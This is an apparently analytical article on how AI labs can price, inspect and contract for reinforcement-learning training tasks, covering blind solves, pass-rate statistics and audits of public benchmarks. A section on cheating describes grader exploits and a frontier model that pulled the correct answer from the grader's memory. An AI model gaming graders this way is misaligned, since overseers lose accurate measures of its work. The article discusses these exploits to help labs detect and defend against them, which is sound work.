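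Testing a task takes only some computer time, and it catches faults that people miss when they read the task. Professional developers screened all 500 software bugs in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page leaves out 16 because they don't run reliably on Epoch's systems. For example, some tests need network access, and some projects don't work with the versions of other software that the task specifies.

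A reference solution and its grader can share a mistake, so the next step is a blind solve, in which another expert does the task without seeing either. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) describes an error that this could catch, in an exam question about speculative decoding, where one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. If the same model does both jobs, it should accept everything, so the acceptance rate is exactly 1. The answer key said the rate would be below 1, because the hardware can produce slightly different numbers in the two jobs. An expert who answered from the theory would have disagreed with the key, prompting someone to check it.

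Blind solving also shows whether the prompt leaves out necessary information and whether the grader tests for things the prompt never mentioned. But it costs almost as much as writing the task. For a task that takes ten hours at $150 an hour, a blind solve could add $1,500. If the two experts disagree, the lab may need a third to decide who is right. A blind solve also follows only one route to an answer, so the grader may still reject other good solutions or accept bad ones.

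### What repeated attempts reveal

The lab then has its own model attempt the task many times. If the true pass rate is p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| True pass rate | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% | 92% |
| 3% | 39% | 86% | 98% |
| 5% | 56% | 96% | over 99% |

A lab that requires one success in 64 attempts will reject more than a quarter of tasks whose true pass rate is 2 percent. With 128 attempts, it will reject about 8 percent of them. Even 64 failures don't prove that a task is impossible, since they are consistent with a pass rate of up to about 4.6 percent (at 95 percent confidence). One founder told Barber and Denain that a pass rate of zero is acceptable if another person has solved the task blind.

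A very low pass rate also wastes training compute. If the pass rate is 2 percent and the lab uses groups of eight attempts, about 85 percent of the groups contain no success, and the model learns nothing from them. At a pass rate of 30 percent, only about 6 percent of the groups contain no success.

Testing a task with repeated attempts is cheap compared with training on it. Auriel's *You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell* includes the record of a 185-message attempt at a programming task, which cost $0.42. At that price, 128 attempts cost about $54. Attempts by a frontier model that works for hours would cost far more, but Barber and Denain report that Mechanize estimates labs spend around $2,400 on compute per task during RL training.

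### Reading attempts and trying to cheat

The pass rate counts every attempt the grader accepts, including any it accepts by mistake, so someone has to read the attempts. Auriel needs about 90 minutes to read ten. She checks whether the model's steps justify its score, where it got stuck, and whether she could have solved the task with the same information. If she couldn't, the environment is flawed, and training on the low score would penalize the model for that flaw.

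In the 185-message attempt, the model's own tests all passed, but the official ones failed. The score is zero whether the model misunderstood the bug or the official tests require something unreasonable, so a reader has to work out which happened.

Reading 128 attempts at nine minutes each would take 19 hours. If the model rarely passes, a lab can save time by reading every success and a few failures. A pass rate of 2 percent means only two or three successes. The successes matter most because an impossible task with a weak grader can have the same pass rate, and in that case every success is a hack.

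Reading a model's attempts can't reveal a trick it hasn't tried yet, so the lab should have an engineer or an AI agent try to get full marks without doing the work. Obvious tricks include submitting nothing, listing every possible answer and searching the environment for the solution. These tricks have worked on well-known benchmarks, according to the research behind the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of guidelines from July 2025. τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, counted empty responses as successes and let agents list every possible answer. SWE-Lancer, which uses freelance programming jobs, didn't fully separate agents from the grading material, so an agent could score 100 percent without solving anything.

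Other tricks take more skill. Auriel mentions a frontier model that METR caught in 2025. The model traced how the grading program had called its code, found the correct answer in the grader's memory and returned it.

An attack on one grader often works on others with the same design, so an engineer can test many tasks in a few hours. Even if every attack fails, a stronger model may still find one that works, so the lab should repeat the test when its model improves and keep reading the model's attempts during training.

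### Expert rankings and a trial training run

A rubric can also give high scores to mediocre work even when no one is cheating. Foody told Sequoia Capital's audience that a rubric should rank 100 attempts in the same order people would. A lab could test this on a smaller scale by having an expert rank eight attempts without seeing the rubric's scores.

Eight attempts make 28 pairs. If the rubric's scores and the expert's ranking put the same attempt ahead in 21 of them, they agree 75 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent by chance. A second expert should rank the attempts too, because 75 percent is a good result if two experts agree only that often. A rubric with four equally weighted yes-or-no criteria can give only five scores, so some of the eight attempts must tie. If experts see large differences between tied attempts, the rubric needs more criteria.

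If each expert spends 15 minutes per attempt at $150 an hour, two rankings cost $600. The rankings cover only the kinds of attempt that the model makes now, and training may push the model towards answers that score well but that no expert has seen.

The last step is to train a small model on a sample of the tasks and test it on different tasks, preferably from another supplier. This measures the improvement the lab is paying for, and it can expose faults that nobody thought to look for. Since even a partly faulty batch can improve a model, the lab should also train a second copy of the original model on an equal number of tasks it already trusts, then compare the two.

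The compute for Mercor's run on 1,800 tasks cost roughly $280 a task. Using a smaller model would cost less. But if both copies attempt each of 400 test tasks once and solve about half, chance alone could separate their scores by up to 7 points (at 95 percent confidence), so only a big difference in quality would show up clearly. The trial also wouldn't identify which tasks are bad, and a small model may be unable to find hacks that a frontier model would.

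### How many tasks to check

A lab can run automatic checks on every task, but it can usually afford expert checks only on a sample. A small sample can easily miss faults. If 10 percent of tasks are faulty, a random sample of 20 has a 12 percent chance of containing no faulty ones (0.9²⁰). If the lab checks 60 tasks and finds no faults, it can be 95 percent confident that the fault rate is below about 5 percent, because 0.95⁶⁰ is just under 0.05. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 percent, it would need to check about 300 tasks and find no faults.

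This assumes that the experts notice every fault. If they notice only 70 percent of faults, finding none in 60 tasks implies a true fault rate below about 7 percent. If they notice every fault and find three faulty tasks in 60, the best estimate is 5 percent, but the true rate could be from about 1 to 14 percent.

Sixty blind solves at $1,500 each cost $90,000, which adds 4.5 percent to the price of an order of 1,000 tasks at $2,000 each. An order of 100 tasks needs a sample of 45 for about the same confidence, which costs $67,500, or about a third of the order's price. Thorough inspection is therefore much easier to afford for a frontier lab that buys in bulk than for a small developer.

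The lab should choose the sample itself, after the whole batch has arrived, so that the vendor can't take extra care over the tasks it expects the lab to check. The sample should include tasks by as many writers as possible. A writer who misunderstands how to write a rubric may make the same mistake in every task, so 60 tasks by three people are weak evidence about a batch written by 50 people.

### Why the hardest tasks are often faulty

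A vendor that selects tasks because current models fail them can greatly raise the share of faulty ones. Suppose writers submit 1,000 tasks, and 100 have wrong answer keys that models never match. Models also fail 20 percent of the other 900, or 180 tasks. If the vendor accepts only tasks that models fail, it accepts 280, of which 100 are faulty. Selection alone has raised the fault rate from 10 percent to about 36 percent.

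The problem grows as models improve. The faulty share of accepted tasks would be 12 percent if models failed 80 percent of the sound tasks, and 69 percent if they failed only 5 percent. A vendor that keeps the same writers and the same acceptance rule will deliver worse batches every time a better model comes out.

The buyers' minimum pass rate guards against wrong answer keys, because a task gets a pass rate of zero if no attempt matches its wrong key. But some wrong keys get through because they match a mistake that models often make.

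Zhai and colleagues' results suggest another way to find wrong keys. The researchers asked models to state their confidence in their answers. On questions whose wording or answer later needed correcting, the models had often been confident in answers that the original key marked wrong. If several strong models confidently give the same answer and that answer differs from the key, an expert should check the key first.

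### What audits of public benchmarks found

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions, used a filter like the one in the example. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to stump AI models, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). If 3 percent of the 70,000 had a wrong answer from the contributor that no model matched, those questions would have made up 16 percent of the 13,000. Reviewers didn't have to check an explanation fully if that took more than five minutes. Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

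The Decoder reports in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* that FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, concluded from published literature that about 29 percent of the exam's biology and chemistry questions had wrong or misleading answers. Phan and colleagues then ran audits of 300 questions and report that experts disagreed with 15.4 percent of the answers overall, and with about 18 percent in a check of biology, chemistry and health. Part of the gap may come from how the auditors defined a fault, since an answer can contradict one paper and agree with another.

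Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed the whole exam. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, so the 73 percent of questions that were repaired or left uncertain can't all be counted as faulty. On questions where the question or answer had been changed, seven models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14 to 52 percent. Many of these questions had therefore looked hard because they were wrong. Some of the gain may be artificial, because models helped to find the errors and suggest repairs, although human experts made the final decisions.

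Screening by professionals doesn't remove the problem. For SWE-bench Verified, 93 developers reviewed tasks made from bug fixes in public code, with three people checking each task. Nobody had paid the original programmers to turn their fixes into tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* described the 500 tasks that passed as "verified to be non-problematic". OpenAI later audited the 27.6 percent of these tasks that models often failed and found that the tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4 percent of the audited tasks, according to its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

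At least 16 percent of the whole benchmark is therefore faulty, even if every task outside the audit was sound. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5 to 10 percent. The rate was much higher among the tasks that models failed, as expected from the filter example.

OpenAI withdrew its endorsement of a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, after finding that roughly 30 percent of its tasks were flawed, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports. The benchmark's tasks also came from real software projects, and many were too strict, too vague or misleading.

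FrontierMath is the closest of these to a commercial purchase of tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns its 300 core mathematics problems. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems, and others reviewed them. A second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers, six missing assumptions and two problems that were too easy to guess, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru.

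A full audit of FrontierMath found far more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, Epoch put the share with errors at 42 percent on its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". After the corrections, all models' scores rose, but their ranking stayed similar. Epoch was reporting faults in its own product, so it had little reason to exaggerate them.

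Contributors earned $7,500 for each of the hardest problems, known as Tier 4, that OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. For earlier work, Epoch's job adverts offered $300 to $1,000 a problem, depending on quality. Epoch's figures imply errors in 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems (38 percent) and 128 of the 300 others (43 percent). The error rates were similar despite the large difference in pay, but harder problems offer more chances to make a mistake, so the better-paid writers may still have been more careful.

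### How far this applies to private training tasks

A lab can't use these audits to estimate what share of a vendor's training tasks is faulty, because the audits covered exam questions, mathematics problems and software bugs. No one has published a similar audit of long office tasks. But the audits do show that experts regularly miss faults in each other's work, even on projects that carry their names. A vendor's reviewers, who may have only a few minutes per task, are unlikely to do much better.

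Private tasks could be worse than public ones because only the vendor and its customers see them. Thousands of outsiders can inspect a popular benchmark, and some gain a reputation by finding its errors. However, a lab that studies its training runs has more reason to look for faults in the tasks than someone who just wants to report a benchmark score.

The same fault can also do less harm in training than on a benchmark. A wrong answer key lowers every model's benchmark score. In training, a task the model always fails only wastes compute, and a pass-rate minimum would remove most such tasks beforehand. Tasks like those in the audits would therefore probably do less damage to a model than their high fault rates suggest.

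A grader that accepts bad work is more dangerous in training than one that rejects good work, and audits of failed tasks aren't designed to find it. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is more relevant to this problem, though it reports how far scores were wrong rather than how many tasks were faulty. The errors could be large. On τ-bench, letting agents list every answer inflated measured performance by 40 percent.

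The checklist's review also found that a sound task can break later. In OSWorld, which tests models on desktop software, changes to live websites had broken some graders, so the benchmark understated performance on its web-browser tasks by 28 percent. A lab that reuses old tasks should rerun their reference solutions before each new training run.

### Tasks that nobody wrote

Inspecting the tasks a vendor delivers doesn't reveal which kinds of task are missing. Suppose a lab orders 1,000 legal tasks and gets 1,000 sound ones, all about finding clauses in contracts. Blind solves, pass rates and expert rankings would all look good, but a model trained on the batch would get no practice at advising a client who wants to break a contract. The lab could check the batch against a list of what lawyers do, but someone who knows the work has to write that list.

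Strict inspection can widen such gaps. Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in fields where experts could settle the answer, such as mathematics and chemistry. In engineering and the humanities, they marked as uncertain most of the questions that had failed the first check. Epoch AI notes that screening left SWE-bench Verified with a biased selection of real programming work, in which every problem is clearly described. A vendor that loses money whenever a reviewer rejects a task will learn to avoid work that is hard to describe or grade.

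Low pay can also leave gaps in the subjects that tasks cover. If every lawyer who negotiates company takeovers turns down a vendor's rate, the vendor may deliver more tasks about leases instead. A lab could check each of those tasks and find nothing wrong, even though takeovers are missing.

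## Setting the price and the contract terms

Once a lab has tested a sample of tasks, it can estimate what share are sound and how much each sound one costs. That cost includes the vendor's price and the expense of training on faulty tasks the lab fails to catch.

### What tasks sell for

Barber and Denain, who published their interviews in January 2026, report a usual price of $200 to $2,000 a task. Contracts often came to six or seven figures a quarter, and one neolab researcher had seen some of $300,000 to $500,000. Mercor's range is wider, from $50 to $10,000. In China, *AI 数据公司凶猛* (Huxiu, 2026) reports prices as high as 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of a user's actions, and around 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a complete record of a piece of office work.

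Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights to a task cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive rights. A task that any lab can buy for $500 would therefore cost $2,000 to $2,500 with exclusive rights. Exclusivity makes sense for a lab only if keeping the task from competitors is worth the extra $1,500 to $2,000. A buyer can compare two quotes directly only if both offer the same rights.

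According to Huxiu, a quote may cover the expert's hours, writing criteria, building the environment and finding mistakes. Some rubrics have more than 100 criteria, which raises the price. Foody also told Sequoia Capital's audience that Mercor can base its price on what an improvement in the model is worth to the customer. A lab that reveals how badly it wants to top a leaderboard may therefore get a higher quote for the same work.

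A lab can't work out what the writers earn from the price alone. Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27 percent in 2025 to 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects 56 percent by 2030, according to the financial document that 茄子 describes. Suppose a task sells for $2,000, takes ten hours, and all of the vendor's direct costs are writers' pay. At a 33 percent margin the writer gets $134 an hour, and at 56 percent $88. But Mercor could raise its margin without cutting pay, for example by selling the same dataset more often.

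Subcontracting can take far more out of the price. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) relays an account of a Chinese lab that ordered 100,000 legal, medical and programming questions with answers at 50 yuan each. The main contractor passed the work on for 30 yuan, a second firm passed it on for 12 to 15, and the students who did it got 1.5 to 3. Labs usually checked only 3 to 5 percent of such orders, so the suppliers polished the first 5 percent and used scripts to fill the rest. These questions were much simpler than RL tasks, but a lab that buys RL tasks could also pay expert rates for work done by students.

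### The argument for expensive tasks

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that labs should pay more for tasks because they spend so much training on them. The three founders of Mechanize started from the price of xAI's Grok 4, which was $15 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). They expected an attempt at a frontier task to take about 500,000 tokens within a year:

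500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $7.50 per attempt

$7.50 × 64 attempts = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 runs = $2,400 over the task's lifetime

In August 2025, attempts averaged about 100,000 tokens in their experience, which comes to $480 of compute over five runs. They concluded that it was already inefficient to pay much less than $500 for a task. A lab that paid only $100 for a task with $2,400 of compute behind it would risk wasting that compute.

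The compute figure may be too high because it uses the $15 that customers paid rather than what the computing cost. If the list price were three times the cost (an assumed markup), the figure would fall from $2,400 to $800. Erdil and colleagues treat the list price as an opportunity cost, since a lab could sell the same computing power to customers. That is correct only if the lab has more customers waiting to buy at that price.

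Actual attempts can also be much cheaper. Auriel's programming attempt cost $0.42, so 320 attempts at that price would cost about $134. Mercor's training run used roughly $280 of compute per task, though it used an open model that smaller labs can afford to train.

Greenblatt estimated $10 to $1,000 of compute for a hard software task. A reader on Redwood Research's blog thought this was 10 or 100 times too low, because a lab might train for 100 steps with 100 attempts at the task in each step. That would be 10,000 attempts, or $75,000 at $7.50 each. But a training step normally includes many different tasks, so few tasks would get close to that many attempts.

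Better tasks make compute more useful, but a lab needn't spend similar amounts on both, even if $2,400 is the right figure for compute per task. It should keep spending on better tasks until another dollar would improve the model more if it went on compute. Suppose that a 1 percent increase in spending on task quality improves performance a quarter as much as a 1 percent increase in compute. The best split is then $600 for the task and $2,400 for compute. If compute per task rises fivefold, spending on the task should too, as Erdil and colleagues say, but their argument doesn't establish the starting ratio.

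Erdil and colleagues also predicted that labs would move away from generated tasks and low-paid contractors and towards full-time experts, whose tasks Mechanize sells.

They forecast that labs would be spending a few thousand dollars per task on flagship models within about a year. Some tasks now cost that much, since Mercor charges up to $10,000. But Foody gave $2,000 as an example price for a complex legal task, and tasks bought in bulk are probably much cheaper. Buying 50,000 tasks a month at $2,000 each would cost $100 million a month, about what Mercor earned per month on average from all its customers in the first half of 2026. So the forecast was roughly right for the most expensive tasks and probably too high for the typical one.

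### The cost of a sound task

A buyer can compare offers by adding up everything a batch costs and dividing by the number of sound tasks in it. Per task, this gives:

cost per sound task = (price + compute + fault rate × damage per fault) ÷ share sound

The damage is any loss a faulty task causes the lab beyond its price and compute, such as the time engineers spend finding and undoing a hack the model has learned.

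Suppose that 40 percent of $100 tasks and 80 percent of $1,000 tasks are sound, and that a faulty task wastes its price and compute but does no other harm. If the lab spends $2,400 on compute per task, each sound task costs it a total of $6,250 when it buys $100 tasks and $4,250 when it buys $1,000 tasks. If it spends $280, the totals are $950 and $1,600. The $100 tasks are the better buy only when the lab spends less than $800 on compute per task, an amount that the lab knows but the vendor usually doesn't.

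The same formula can show whether higher pay for writers is worthwhile. In the earlier invented example, 57.5 percent of tasks were sound when a vendor paid $150 an hour and 65 percent when it paid $250. A ten-hour task then costs $1,500 or $2,500 in pay. If the vendor adds no margin, compute is $2,400 and D is the damage per fault, the costs are:

at $150 an hour: (1,500 + 2,400 + 0.425D) ÷ 0.575

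at $250 an hour: (2,500 + 2,400 + 0.35D) ÷ 0.65

The higher rate is cheaper only if a fault that gets through does more than about $3,800 of damage. (The earlier threshold of $16,000 was for twelve-hour tasks and covered the whole difference in value between a sound task and a poor one.) If the vendor adds enough margin to keep a quarter of the price, the threshold rises to about $5,800. If the vendor adds no margin and each task uses more than about $6,200 of compute, the higher rate is cheaper even if faults do no damage.

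The lab could spend the money on finding faults instead of paying everyone more. Suppose checking each task costs $300, catches 60 percent of the faulty tasks and rejects no sound ones, and the lab trains only on tasks that pass. The table shows the cost per sound task.

| What the buyer pays for | Faults do no damage | Each fault does $3,800 of damage |
|---|---|---|
| $150 an hour, no check | $6,780 | $9,590 |
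| $250 an hour, no check | $7,540 | $9,580 |
| $150 an hour and a $300 check | $6,240 | $7,360 |

The check gives the better result in both columns, partly because the lab doesn't waste compute on the tasks it rejects. If each fault does $3,800 of damage, the check would still be worthwhile at $1,500 a task, the price of a blind solve. With the check in place, raising pay to $250 makes sense only if each fault does more than about $12,300 of damage.

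This result depends on the check catching the most harmful faults. The 40 percent it misses may cause most of the damage if they are graders that only a stronger model can exploit. Higher pay could then be worth more, but only if better-paid writers build graders that are harder to exploit. The calculation also assumes, as before, that better writers have higher outside wages.

### What contract terms can fix

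A contract can reduce the fault rate by attracting better suppliers or by giving them more reason to be careful.

| Term | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | Writers who rush | Slow work earns more |
| Pay per task | Slow work; able writers who want to earn more | Skipping checks earns more |
| Payment on acceptance | Faults that reviewers can see | Unfair rejections drive experts away |
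| Free replacement of faulty tasks | Vendors that know their tasks are poor | The lab still loses its compute |
| Money held back until after training | Faults that appear late | Small vendors may need the cash |
| Named authors | Cheap substitutes for the promised experts | People can lend their names |
| Trial batches from rival vendors | Choosing among unfamiliar vendors | The best writers may work only on the trial |
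| Payment by model improvement | Tasks that look good but teach little | The lab's own training affects the result |

Snorkel AI's *Join our expert community* offers experts payment for each task, at rates that depend on the task's complexity and their experience. A good writer who works quickly can earn more this way than at a flat hourly rate. Under Bespoke Labs' *Human Data for RL (Contract)*, applicants who pass the first screening write one problem and get paid only if the company accepts it. If it does, they can submit as many as they like.

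Paying only for accepted tasks can attract good writers at a lower cost per sound task. In the earlier example with four groups, a vendor paying by the hour would have to pay everyone $240 an hour to attract the group whose outside wage is $240, or about $3,690 per sound task. Suppose the vendor instead paid $3,000 for each accepted ten-hour task, and reviewers accepted every sound task and rejected every faulty one. That group would still average $240 an hour, because 80 percent of its tasks are sound, while the less skilled groups would average $150 and $195. Each sound task would cost the vendor $3,000.

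But if reviewers wrongly rejected a fifth of the sound tasks, the $240 group would average $192 an hour and leave. The other two groups would stay, because they have worse alternatives. Careless reviewing can therefore cause adverse selection, and a vendor that pays on acceptance should let writers appeal rejections.

Free replacement of faulty tasks works like a guarantee on a used car, since it costs a careful vendor less than a careless one. Suppose each replacement costs $1,500 to make. If the lab finds every fault, a vendor whose tasks are 90 percent sound expects to spend about $170 on replacements for each task it sells, and a vendor whose tasks are 57.5 percent sound expects to spend about $1,110. If the lab finds only a quarter of the faults, these costs fall to about $40 and $180, and the careless vendor can easily afford to offer the same guarantee.

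Holding money back is more useful if the lab applies the fault rate it finds in a sample to the whole batch. Suppose the lab orders 1,000 tasks for $2 million, holds back $400,000, and rechecks 60 random tasks after training. In the earlier example, a vendor saved $1,700 by delivering a poor task instead of a sound one, so each percentage point of faulty tasks in the batch saves it $17,000. If the checkers notice 70 percent of faults, the lab can remove the profit from careless work by deducting about $24,300 for each percentage point of faulty tasks they find in the sample. If the lab penalized only the individual faulty tasks it found, each penalty would have to be about $40,000 to have the same effect.

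A vendor with a true fault rate of 10 percent would expect to lose $170,000 under this arrangement and would probably add that to its price. Chance could easily change the deduction by $80,000 either way, which is a lot for a firm with 20 employees. The vendor also has to trust the lab's count of faulty tasks, so an outside expert should settle disputes.

A lab that knows who wrote each task can more easily find all the tasks by a writer who has made one serious mistake. A vendor may not want to reveal names, in case the lab hires its best people, but a code for each writer would serve the same purpose. Huxiu and Z Finance both mention experts who lend their names to data they didn't write, so the lab should also be able to interview a few of the writers about their tasks. seanzcai, who advises data vendors, says that buyers often can't tell how a dataset was made. In *An AI Bubble is a human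 data problem*, he suggests that vendors provide an audit-style report of where their data came from and who checked it.

A lab could also use the contract to set a minimum rate for writers and forbid subcontracting without its consent. Rates vary enough between platforms for this to matter.

Trial batches let a lab compare vendors before placing a large order. But a vendor can assign its best writers to the trial and others to the main order, much like the Chinese suppliers who polished the first 5 percent. The lab should require the trial's writers to do a set share of the main order, and keep sampling tasks at random after the trial.

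Paying vendors for model improvement seems to give them the right incentive, because improvement is what the lab wants. Sacra's *AfterQuery shifting to outcome contracts* says that in AfterQuery's biggest deals, customers are paying to get a model from failing a real workflow to completing it reliably. But improvement also depends on the customer's model, compute and training methods. A vendor that can't see the training run would want a higher price for that risk, or accept only customers whose models are easy to improve.

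Z Finance says that Chinese labs have begun to test what each vendor's data contributes to training, and to blacklist vendors whose data doesn't help. A lab can threaten a ban without having a formula for the fee, but if it relies on one noisy comparison, it may ban a good vendor.

### Why paying for difficulty can backfire

A lab might offer a bonus for tasks that current models usually fail. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why a bonus for one part of a job can make another part worse. Suppose a writer can spend time making a task harder or making its grader fairer. The lab can measure difficulty from the pass rate, but it can't measure fairness. The writer earns a fixed sum plus a bonus:

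pay = fixed sum + b × measured difficulty

If b is above zero, the writer's pay rises with an extra hour spent on difficulty but not with one spent on fairness. If both hours are equally tiring, the writer does best to spend no time on fairness. To get both kinds of work, the lab has to make an hour on each equally rewarding. If it can't reward fairness, the only way to make them equal is to set b to zero.

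Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do some work for a fixed wage alone. If the bonus b is zero, the writer has no financial reason to favor making the task hard over making the grader fair, or the reverse, and can divide the time as the lab asks. Fixed pay is then better than any bonus for difficulty if a hard task with an unfair grader is worthless.

Real writers also care about their reputation and the quality of their work, so a small bonus wouldn't make all of them ignore the grader. But they can easily make a task harder by making it worse. Z Finance describes benchmarks with ambiguous prompts, graders that reject correct solutions, and unrelated problems joined to lower the success rate. The companies that made these benchmarks also sold training data, and low scores encouraged labs to buy it. Seanzcai describes the same incentive in the United States and writes that "difficulty,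 in isolation, is cheap". He adds that people are even better than models at reward hacking, especially when they earn $20 an hour.

A lab can avoid rewarding extra difficulty by paying the same price for every sound task whose pass rate falls within a set range, such as 3 to 70 percent.

Payment by improvement has the same weakness if the lab measures improvement on a single benchmark. The vendor will write tasks that resemble the benchmark and neglect the rest of the job. A secret set of test tasks from another supplier makes it harder for the vendor to do this. The lab could also reward fairness directly, for example by paying a second engineer for every way they find to cheat the grader. The lab should improve its measurements before it offers large bonuses, because a bonus makes any flaw in the measurement more expensive.

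### An order for 1,000 legal tasks

Suppose a lab wants 1,000 tasks that cover a broad range of legal work. To avoid gaps, it first pays a senior lawyer to list the kinds of work the tasks should cover and sets a quota for each.

The lab buys 700 tasks with definite answers, such as calculating the maximum liability under a set of contracts, at Foody's example price of $2,000 each. Another 200 tasks involve negotiation or advice. For each of these, a senior lawyer spends three hours on the outline and the criteria at $400 an hour, the rate PYMNTS reported from adverts for civil rights attorneys. A less senior lawyer then works for 12 hours at an assumed $150 an hour. The labour costs $3,000 per task, so the lab pays $4,000 if the vendor keeps a quarter of the price.

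The lab generates the last 100 tasks itself. A program changes a date or a cross-reference in a sound contract, and the model must then find the resulting problems. The program can grade the answer by comparing it with the change it made. The assumed cost of $50 a task includes a quick look by a lawyer.

| Item | Number | Assumed cost each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with definite answers | 700 | $2,000 | $1,400,000 |
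| Negotiation and advice tasks | 200 | $4,000 | $800,000 |
| Generated tasks | 100 | $50 | $5,000 |
| Repeated attempts by the lab's model | 1,000 | $50 | $50,000 |
| Blind solves of tasks with definite answers | 120 | $1,500 | $180,000 |
| Blind solves of negotiation and advice tasks | 40 | $3,000 | $120,000 |
| **Total before training** | | | **$2,555,000** |

Two rival vendors each deliver 30 of the 700 tasks as a trial, and the lab has experts solve all 60 blind. A trial this small can reveal only a large difference in quality. If 10 percent of one vendor's tasks and 30 percent of the other's are faulty, the lab should expect about three faulty tasks in the first batch and nine in the second. The lab then gives the better vendor the remaining 640 tasks and has experts solve a random 60 of those blind.

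No writer may supply more than 20 tasks, and each task is labeled with a code that identifies its writer. If a blind solve reveals a fault, the lab rechecks that writer's other tasks. The lab pays 80 percent of the price when it accepts a task and the rest after training, with deductions based on a new random sample. It pays no bonus for a low pass rate. The vendor can appeal a rejection to an independent lawyer.

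Suppose that 750 of the 1,000 tasks are sound, the checks catch 150 of the 250 faulty ones, and each faulty task the lab trains on does $3,800 of damage. Suppose also that the vendors price accepted tasks to cover the rejected ones, so the lab still pays the full amount in the table. If compute costs $2,400 per task, each sound task costs the lab about $6,630 with the checks and $7,410 without them. The inspection costs $350,000 and saves about $930,000 in compute and damage.

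If compute costs only $280 per task, inspection still lowers the cost of a sound task, from about $4,580 to $4,230. But if faults also did no damage, inspection would raise that cost from about $3,310 to $3,720. A lab could then skip most of the blind solves and rely on the cheaper automatic checks.
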